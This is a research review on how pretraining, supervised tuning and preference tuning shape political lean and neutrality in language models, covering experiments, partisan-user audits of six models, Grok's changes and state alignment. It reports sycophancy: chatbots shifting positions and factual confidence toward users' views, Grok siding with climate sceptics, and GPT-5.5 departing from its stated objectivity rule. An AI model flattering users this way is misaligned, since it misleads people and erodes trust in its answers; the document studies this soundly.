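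Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, had models respond to 89 political statements in their own words, using 30 versions of each prompt. Base models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families scored around zero overall, and the tuned versions scored further left in all three families. GPT-4, also tuned, was close to the centre, so tuning doesn't have to produce a strong lean.

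Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same shift in newer models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B to support or oppose the policies in a large survey of American voters. On the 2022 questions, the Falcon and Qwen base models scored close to voters who identify with neither party, while the Llama base model scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three scored near −2.75, compared with an average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. Qwen had moved 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0.

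They conclude that tuning introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. For Llama, "amplifies" is more accurate, because more than half of the tuned model's distance from zero was there before tuning. The base models' central scores came from a near-even mixture of liberal and conservative choices. Because the test allowed no balanced answers, these scores show only that the base models didn't consistently favor one side, which is not enough to call them neutral.

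A shift in a model's survey answers may also have little effect on users. The team had earlier found that talking to a chatbot moved people toward its position. In a newer experiment, people moved only when the researchers had told the model to argue for a side, and ordinary conversations with the same models had no detectable effect.

### Why base models are hard to question

A base model has no fixed character like the Assistant, so its answers depend on who seems to be writing. One can describe its answer to a political question as an average over possible writers:

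P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(writer | prompt) × P(answer | writer, prompt).

A small change in a prompt's wording can change which writer a base model is likely to imitate, and so change its answer to the same political question. In Faulborn and colleagues' experiment, the smallest Llama base model looked moderately left-wing when prompted with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing when prompted with "Please respond to the provided statement". A test using only one of these prompts would have suggested a clear political lean.

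A base model can appear centrist for reasons unrelated to politics. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first. Its answers would have looked perfectly centrist when averaged over the two orders.

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, tried to solve this problem by telling the model who is answering. For each of 192 members of the Swiss parliament, they showed the model the member's yes-or-no answers to 60 questions from a questionnaire. The model then predicted the member's answer to another question, about a general attitude such as whether the free market benefits everyone in the long run. They tested seven such attitudes. The bias score for an attitude is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members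 who said yes, in percentage points.

The examples were needed to get base models to answer in the right format, because without them "yes" and "no" were usually not among a model's ten most likely next tokens. In the table, the ± figures show how widely the probabilities of "yes" varied, and the bias is the average size of the seven scores, ignoring their direction.

| Model | Yes and no predictions | Average probability of yes | Average bias | Correct predictions |
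|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 790 and 432 | 58% ± 23 | 12.8 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 566 and 656 | 44% ± 38 | 28.7 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 860 and 362 | 55% ± 9 | 9.2 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 651 and 571 | 50% ± 41 | 9.4 | 84% |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0 and 1,222 | 0% | 50.8 | 35% |
| OLMo 7B, tuned | 66 and 1,156 | 10% ± 25 | 46.0 | 37% |

The Llama base models' low bias is less impressive than it seems. The members were fairly evenly divided on five of the seven attitudes, so a model that ignored the questions and always gave "yes" a probability of 50% would have an average bias of about 12, roughly the same as the base models. The base models were also right less often than someone who always guessed the majority answer, who would be right 62% of the time.

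The OLMo averages are unreliable. The base model predicted "no" every time, which reflects the answer format rather than a political view. Several of the OLMo bias scores are also lower than the formula allows. On digitalisation, for example, 89% of members said yes, so no score can be below −89, but the published score for the base model is −94.5.

Tuning changed some of Llama's predictions considerably. The 70B base model overestimated by 21 points the share of members who thought it best for a child when one parent stays at home, and the tuned version underestimated it by 27. But Haller and colleagues found no general liberal or conservative tilt in either version. This is surprising, since the tuned version of the same model answered almost like a strong Democrat in the American survey. The contrast may not hold up, because the surveys cover different countries and seven attitudes are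 very few. If it does, it suggests that the lean belongs to the character the model adopts by default. When the prompt supplies another person's opinions, the tuned 70B model can follow them across the political spectrum with 84% accuracy.

### Changing only the post-training data

The best way to find out what tuning does is to tune one base model on different data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models. They used two popular public datasets for supervised tuning: WildChat, which records real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. They then asked each model 550 questions about contested values, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the free-text answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

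Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts matched the datasets' relevant examples, of which 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

This is strong evidence that supervised tuning can produce balanced answers, and that the form of the answers depends on the training examples. It also shows that a chatbot can be balanced without its developer aiming for that. People collected WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions rather than how to answer political questions. Models trained on WildChat copied the neutrality of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned.

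Preference tuning did much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods, including DPO, on two widely used preference datasets and report minimal changes in stance. They attribute this to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in style or length. However, in the results they give for abortion, immigration and climate change, the neutral share fell under all three methods, by between 5 and 24 points. If raters rewarded balance, it should have risen. Ordinary ratings of helpfulness may therefore slightly reduce neutrality, at least in these public datasets.

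Preference tuning can change a model's political stances when the preferred and rejected answers take different stances. Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of answers in which one supported a position and the other opposed it, then varied which one counted as preferred. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises drift from the starting model, hardly changed it, though weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. A company whose preference data favour neutral answers could therefore produce a much more neutral model than these public datasets do.

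Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) suggests that supervised tuning also matters most for some behaviour of much larger models. The team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised tuning, and the resulting models performed very similarly to the finished products on tests of safety and misaligned behaviour. None of the tests measured political answers, and the team warns against assuming that the finding holds for other companies' models.

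Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most precise experiment on the lean in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took 200 OpinionQA questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, and made 25 paraphrases of each question they used for training. They then tuned three base models on eleven versions of the data that differed only in their mix of answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic in steps of 10%.

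The tuned models exaggerated the majority in their data. If more than half of the training answers were Democratic, the model agreed with Democrats at an even higher rate, and the same happened with Republicans. The effect remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so it did not arise only from always picking the likeliest option, which would turn a 60% probability into a 100% rate. The effect was much weaker when models reasoned before answering. Models also shifted in the same direction, but by less, on questions that the training data did not cover.

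If real tuning data work the same way, a modest imbalance among the examples could produce a larger one in the chatbot. About 86% of the political documents in OLMo 3's supervised tuning data lean left, so this effect could explain some of the lean after tuning. But Liu and colleagues trained only on opinion questions, whereas politics makes up under 3% of OLMo's data, so the size of the effect may be very different.

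Data with no political content can also change a model's politics. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Liu and colleagues found that students picked up their teachers' partisan preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Many developers train on other models' outputs, so searching the training data for political documents could miss an important source of the lean.

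Some changes may not come from political opinions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tuned a model to prefer either coastal or Southern sports teams, expecting the coastal version to become liberal and the Southern version conservative. Both versions' political answers differed greatly from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear liberal or conservative direction. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) likewise found that tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarisation significantly changed models' scores. Comparisons of base and tuned models therefore need a control group tuned on unrelated material, which those by Faulborn's and Aldahoul's teams did not have.

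### What each stage seems to contribute

Balanced answers come mainly from post-training, and in the public experiments they came mainly from supervised examples. Pretraining gives a model the ability to write a balanced answer, but nobody has shown that base models do so by default. The public experiments used small models and did not include methods such as Anthropic's character training, which rewards neutrality directly, so reinforcement learning may contribute more to neutrality in the leading chatbots than it did in those experiments.

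The lean probably has two sources. Pretraining text teaches the model which opinions tend to go together and gives it a modest tilt to the left, which appears in OLMo's base model and in Llama 3.1 70B on one of the two surveys. Tuning then gives the model a more consistent character to answer as, and this character usually picks the left-wing option when it has to choose. Tuned models also answer with more certainty, as expected from their loss of calibration, so a slight tendency can become a nearly fixed choice.

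Pretraining also partly shapes the reward models used in post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or ties to other people. The same difference was already present in the base models. This shows that two developers could use identical ratings and still reward somewhat different values, though the difference found here isn't party-political.

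Most of the factual content must come from pretraining, because its dataset is so much larger. OLMo's pretraining dataset, Dolma 3, takes up 4.05 terabytes, while the supervised tuning data takes up 3 gigabytes. Given the shares of political documents in each, the model is probably trained on over a thousand times as much political text before tuning as during it. Tuning mostly determines which parts of this knowledge appear in an answer and in whose voice. Tam's finding that partisan representations remain in Llama after tuning is consistent with this.

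The effect of tuning may also depend on how openly a question raises the subject. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which models showed little racial prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but a good deal when it only hinted at race through African American English. The contrast was sharpest in models tuned on human feedback. If political tuning works the same way, a model could be carefully balanced about a question that names abortion, but less so about a story in which a character is deciding whether to have one.

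## Whether the neutrality survives partisan users, long conversations and retraining

Two studies from March 2026 on how chatbots respond to partisan users appear to contradict each other. One found that chatbots pull people away from political extremes, and the other found that chatbots move toward the user's existing views.

### Moderating users or agreeing with them

In the Financial Times column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March), Burn-Murdoch tested how popular chatbots would shape conversations about policy and society. He took the users' views from tens of thousands of answers, which Language Log traces to the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. All the chatbots nudged users away from the most extreme positions. On average, Grok pushed users toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed them toward the centre-left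 by similar amounts. The effect remained when the chatbots had information about a user's politics. They also almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism.

No real users took part, according to the criticism that UnHerd (2026) published a week later. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and told half of them what to believe on the basis of the survey. He then averaged each user's initial opinion with the chatbot's reply:

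new opinion = 0.8 × (user's opinion) + 0.2 × (chatbot's position).

UnHerd objects that nothing justifies the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study of persuasion in the journal *Science*, but that study used models instructed to persuade people, and it does not show that everyone moves a fifth of the way toward a chatbot's view. The formula also produces much of the result by itself. Whenever the chatbot's position is less extreme than the user's, the user's new opinion has to be less extreme too. If two users get the same reply, their opinions end up exactly 20% closer together, whatever the reply was. UnHerd's complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is unfair, because he reports that the effect remained after he allowed for it.

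*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the personal blog From Arse to Elbow, points out that Burn-Murdoch's charts place most Americans left of centre, with many at the far-left end. After questioning Burn-Murdoch online, the blogger concluded that the underlying scale exaggerates party differences and that its far-left position is roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the "extreme" users whose views the chatbots moderated were ordinary Democrats.

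The second study, *AI Pandering* (2026), is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues also simulated users, by having a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each character argued with ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) or Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, in a cranky, curious or sympathetic tone, without ever stating its ideology. It tried to win the chatbot over and ended the conversation once it thought it had succeeded or never would. The chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

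That rate is hard to interpret, because some of the characters' claims are easy to accept. The right-wing populist, for example, argues that people have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot could agree with this without departing from its usual answer, and the simulated user might then declare that it had won. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the users gave way instead of the chatbots, since in most conditions the users held their original position in over 85% of conversations.

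The factual questions at the end of each conversation are better evidence. They were worded identically for every user, so consistent differences in the answers must come from the conversation. When the researchers asked both chatbots to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, each gave different users different ratings for the same facts, such as that the 2020 US election was secure.

Answers in ordinary sentences varied much less. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" in about 60% to 70% of conversations with the most conservative characters and in over 85% of those with centrists and liberals. For Grok, the range was about 65% to 75%. The softer answers usually acknowledged concerns or allegations and then explained that investigations had found no evidence, so the user still got the right information. On the main cause of global warming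 and on whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT's answers did not vary with the user's politics, and Grok's varied only slightly.

Bisbee and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. To check how real users affect the model, they examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. ChatGPT's vocabulary would thus score about 0.64 points higher with a user who used only conservative terms than with one who used only liberal terms. But people often repeat each other's words just to stay on the subject. The conversations were also with GPT-3.5 and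 GPT-4, which are now obsolete.

The findings of the two studies are compatible, because they measure movement from different starting points. Put opinions on a scale from −10 to 10. Let *u* be the user's opinion and *d* the position the chatbot would express to a user it knew nothing about. Suppose it moves a fraction *s* of the way from *d* toward *u*. Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, the user's opinion then changes by

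0.2 × (1 − *s*) × (*d* − *u*),

which is a move toward the chatbot's default for any *s* below 1. Take a user at 8 and a chatbot with a default of 0 that moves three-quarters of the way. The chatbot replies at 6, and the user ends up at 7.6. Bisbee and colleagues would call this pandering, because the chatbot has moved six points to please the user. Burn-Murdoch would call it moderation, because the user is now less extreme.

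Other differences between the designs also help explain the contrast. Burn-Murdoch's method, as UnHerd describes it, combines an initial opinion with a reply, so agreement has little room to build up over many turns. In some tests he also told the chatbots the users' politics, whereas Bisbee and colleagues left the chatbots to infer them from an argument. Neither study found that chatbots often endorse plain falsehoods, and neither measured whether any real person changed their mind.

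### Why preference tuning rewards agreement

In the earlier gun control example, training on ratings produced a sycophantic chatbot once the model could tell which side its user was on. Raters do not need a strong taste for agreement to cause this. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a lead of only 0.2. With the penalty setting β at 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

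e^(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4.

A model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers use ratings as a stand-in for the quality of a model's answers, but beyond a certain point, training the model to score higher makes its answers worse.

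Sycophancy has causes besides reinforcement learning from ratings. *Framing the Narrative* cites research in which larger models and instruction-tuned models were more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political ones where the prompt identified the user as liberal or conservative. Users may also encourage sycophancy. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that sycophantic chatbots validate people's opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer them. Heterodox Academy reports that after a user pushed back, some models flattered the user in around 10% of responses and others in over 50%, and that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 flattered users more than some of their predecessors.

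On political questions, models respond to both the user's identity and the user's opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the two, and Timoneda cites it as evidence that a label such as "conservative" and a stated opinion affect answers through different channels. A chatbot could therefore learn to ignore one and still respond to the other.

The effect may also be stronger in one direction. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* compared how far six models moved toward askers described as Democrats and as Republicans. It proposes that models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a Democratic answer. To test this, the researchers took 30 of the most partisan survey questions and asked the models which answer they thought the asker wanted to hear. If the proposal is right, part of the left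 lean in standard tests is sycophancy toward an imagined researcher. Alternatively, models whose default answers are already close to the Democratic ones may have little room to move further left.

Chatbots that remember their users have more opportunity to be sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested this with real people, who rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. When the researchers had models guess the participants' politics from past interactions, most participants rated the guesses as somewhat or very accurate. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, which can carry information about a user's politics from one chat into another. A user may therefore get a tailored answer to a question that contains no political cue.

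An MIT study of 16 million answers about a US election found that models can be sensitive to steering (Fortune, 2025). One remedy is to personalise less. Cen, one of the researchers, suggests that a chatbot start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. This would help with the first answer, but later answers would still have to stay fair as the chatbot learns more about the user.

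Knowing about the problem doesn't fully protect users either. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, models an adviser that knows more than the user and cares about both accuracy and how the user feels. This gives the adviser an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe. A user who underestimates that incentive mistakes the adviser's agreement for evidence. A sophisticated user anticipates the tilt and corrects for it, but the adviser also makes its messages less responsive to the facts, and the user can't recover the information they leave out.

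### How six models treated the same question from different users

Timoneda's study is the most detailed test of partisan pressure on current models. He registered his plan in advance and ran 7,500 conversations. In each, a scripted user revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored it from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means it should be illegal in all cases and 10 means it should be legal in all cases. On climate change, 10 is the scientific consensus.

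| Model | Abortion answers that took no position | Range of average abortion scores across user groups | Average climate score, strongly sceptical users | Average climate score, users who strongly accept the science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | too few answers | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
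| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | 9.47 | 10.00 |

Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it sets out both sides in detail. A neutral chatbot should therefore have a high figure in the first column. Gemma never took a position. When asked about abortion, it first gave a long account of both sides, and when pressed, it said that the question had no objective answer. It did this with every kind of user.

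GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, and the position depended on the user. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but usually gave strong conservatives something closer to a compromise. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for objectivity by default, so the model clearly departed from the written rule. This shift is also the most secure of the abortion results. Most of the other models took a position so rarely that their apparent shifts could reflect which users they gave a position to. When Timoneda scored every missing answer in the way that would most weaken the pattern, only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion remained.

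Claude instead varied in how often it took a position, doing so in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Its positions were moderate on average, so this difference would not show up in a measure of its lean. Timoneda used Claude, GPT and Grok through their APIs, which normally leave out the consumer apps' system prompts. The even-handedness rules in the Claude app's system prompt might have reduced the difference.

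The models were much better at sticking to the evidence than at staying neutral. On climate change, four models gave nearly the same answer to every user. Gemma became evasive with sceptics, taking a position in only about half of its answers, but the answers that took one still scored 9.47 on average. Every model condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

Grok was the exception on climate. It agreed outright with sceptical users in 22% to 31% of its answers to them, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because Grok averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user and only 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the science. Something about the longer conversation lowered its scores even when agreeing with the user would have raised them. Pressing for a direct answer moved Grok back toward the consensus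 by 0.85 points each time, so not every kind of pressure makes a model less accurate.

In longer conversations, a model can also show a lean before anyone asks for its opinion. In an unplanned analysis, Timoneda scored the models' replies while users were still explaining their views on abortion. DeepSeek's replies moved closer to the user's view with each message, and by the fourth they averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. When users then asked for its position directly, DeepSeek declined to give one three-quarters of the time, although it had already shown considerable sympathy for theirs. Timoneda also cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. OpenAI's finding that charged wording reduces objectivity came from single messages, so the reduction may be larger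 in a real argument.

Tam suspected that the neutrality of tuned models would break down as they learned more about a user's politics. On abortion, DeepSeek fits her prediction but Gemma contradicts it, so the breakdown is not an inevitable result of how language models work. When Timoneda's users gave their opinion on pineapple pizza, all six models, including Gemma, moved toward it, so an inability to please people does not explain why neutrality survives.

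### Models that play a partisan

Models readily adopt a political role when an operator assigns one ("You are a conservative"), which is different from a user telling the model about their own politics ("I am a conservative"). In an audit by Bućan and colleagues, which Timoneda cites, a political persona in the system prompt affected the answers more than the choice of model did. Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a web app that first shows a neutral answer from Gemini and then offers a menu of ideological ones. Its developer created the alternatives just by changing the prompt.

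A model can write in a partisan voice on request and still be neutral, but the role might also affect how it judges facts. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues gave eight models political and demographic identities, then had them interpret numerical evidence and judge whether news headlines were true. The identities made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence about gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

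This result differs from the earlier experiments in which models didn't reproduce human patterns of motivated reasoning, and the difference probably depends on the task and the prompt. The models may also have been playing their role well, since a model told to be a partisan might reasonably portray one who misreads inconvenient data. But a business that gives its chatbot a political personality to attract customers probably still expects it to read a table correctly, and on this evidence it can't rely on that.

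### Changing Grok's politics

The best-known attempt to change a chatbot's politics is xAI's. The company's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants. In 2023, after an early audit found that Grok leaned left, they promised to make it more neutral. By 2025, according to research that Timoneda cites, xAI had moved Grok's answers to the right on a fixed set of political questions.

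In July 2025, after a change to the instructions for its public replies on X, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions in code separate from the underlying model. If that account is right, the episode shows how easily instructions can override a model's usual behaviour without retraining, but it is weak evidence about what retraining does.

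Timoneda's comparison of two releases is more informative about gradual change. He ran his abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with whoever was asking, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 with them, but it still agreed with conservatives, averaging 0.83 with strong conservatives. It was also the only one of the six current models whose answers about gun control shifted with the user's views on abortion.

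A simple average would have hidden most of the change between the two Grok releases. With refusals scored as 5, they averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so both would have looked centrist. The comparison is limited because the February conversations were not part of the registered plan and a single model scored both sets. Timoneda also can't tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training Grok for something else.

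How far Grok still contradicts its owner's side depends on the question. It contradicted that side about the Minneapolis shooting in January 2026. In Burn-Murdoch's tests, Grok, like the other chatbots, almost never endorsed claims about rigged elections. Bisbee and colleagues found that it recommended Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did but, if anything, agreed less often with the conservative side of an argument. These results all date from the first quarter of 2026, while the climate answers that sided with sceptics came from Grok 4.3 in July, so Grok may have become less likely to contradict the right. However, the studies used different questions, and only repeated tests with the same script could show whether it has.

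A model's politics also seem harder to change than its manner. The Stanford survey found that the public perceived xAI's models as strongly left-leaning in 2025, despite two years of promises. By 2026, two separate studies put Grok to the right of its competitors, but it still gave evidence-based answers to most factual questions. The training text contains the same court rulings and temperature records no matter who owns the company, and a developer who wanted Grok to deny them consistently would have to train against much of what it had learned.

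### Small datasets and state rules

An outsider with an open model can change its politics cheaply. In 2023, the researcher David Rozado tuned an existing model into a right-leaning chatbot called RightWingGPT for less than $300 in computing costs. Tuning often needs little data. Timoneda notes that developers have taught base models to follow instructions of every kind with about 13,000 examples, and in one case with 1,000. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that partisan tuning may need less one-sided data than one would expect, because their models exaggerated whichever view held the majority in the training answers.

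States can set the direction too. China's rules for public AI services require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. A model built under these rules may still look ordinary in a Western test. Burn-Murdoch found that DeepSeek nudged Americans toward the centre-left about as much as GPT and Gemini did. Timoneda found that it readily discussed independence for Catalonia and moved toward the user's side on it, although Chinese rules restrict discussion of secession closer to home. He ran the model on his own computers, so any filters in DeepSeek's app did not apply. A test built on abortion and gun control would miss state alignment that affects only a few subjects, such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

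The language of a question can matter as much as its subject. In a study that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English. We can't tell from these figures whether anyone at Google intended the difference.

Other developers can sometimes reverse state alignment. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided questions about Tiananmen and similar subjects, so in February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version that answered them, after retraining the model on tens of thousands of prompts about censored topics.

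This reversal is a useful test of the claim that neutrality is unreal if retraining can remove it. Perplexity removed R1's evasiveness with a modest amount of data, but the evasiveness had been real. The original model consistently evaded questions about 1989, however they were worded, and this behavior had a cause in its weights. The same standard should apply to balanced answers about abortion. If a few thousand examples could turn Gemma into a campaigner, that would not show that it had been one all along.

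Because retraining is cheap, users can rely less on a model's neutrality. That neutrality depends on the developer's intentions at each release and on the operator who writes the system prompt. If the weights are open, anyone can produce a partisan version and offer it under a new name. Customers who need correct answers give developers some reason to leave the facts alone, but this doesn't protect neutrality on questions like abortion, where a model can take either side without making a factual error.

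Changes of this kind are also hard to see. A newspaper prints the same text for all its readers, so its rivals can point out when its politics shift. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, so someone who receives a balanced answer can't know that another user received a partisan one. Timoneda proposes that developers publish, for every release, how often the model takes a position with each kind of user and how far that position moves with the user's politics. It may be too late to measure this for older models. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, and Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because he had saved the February conversations.
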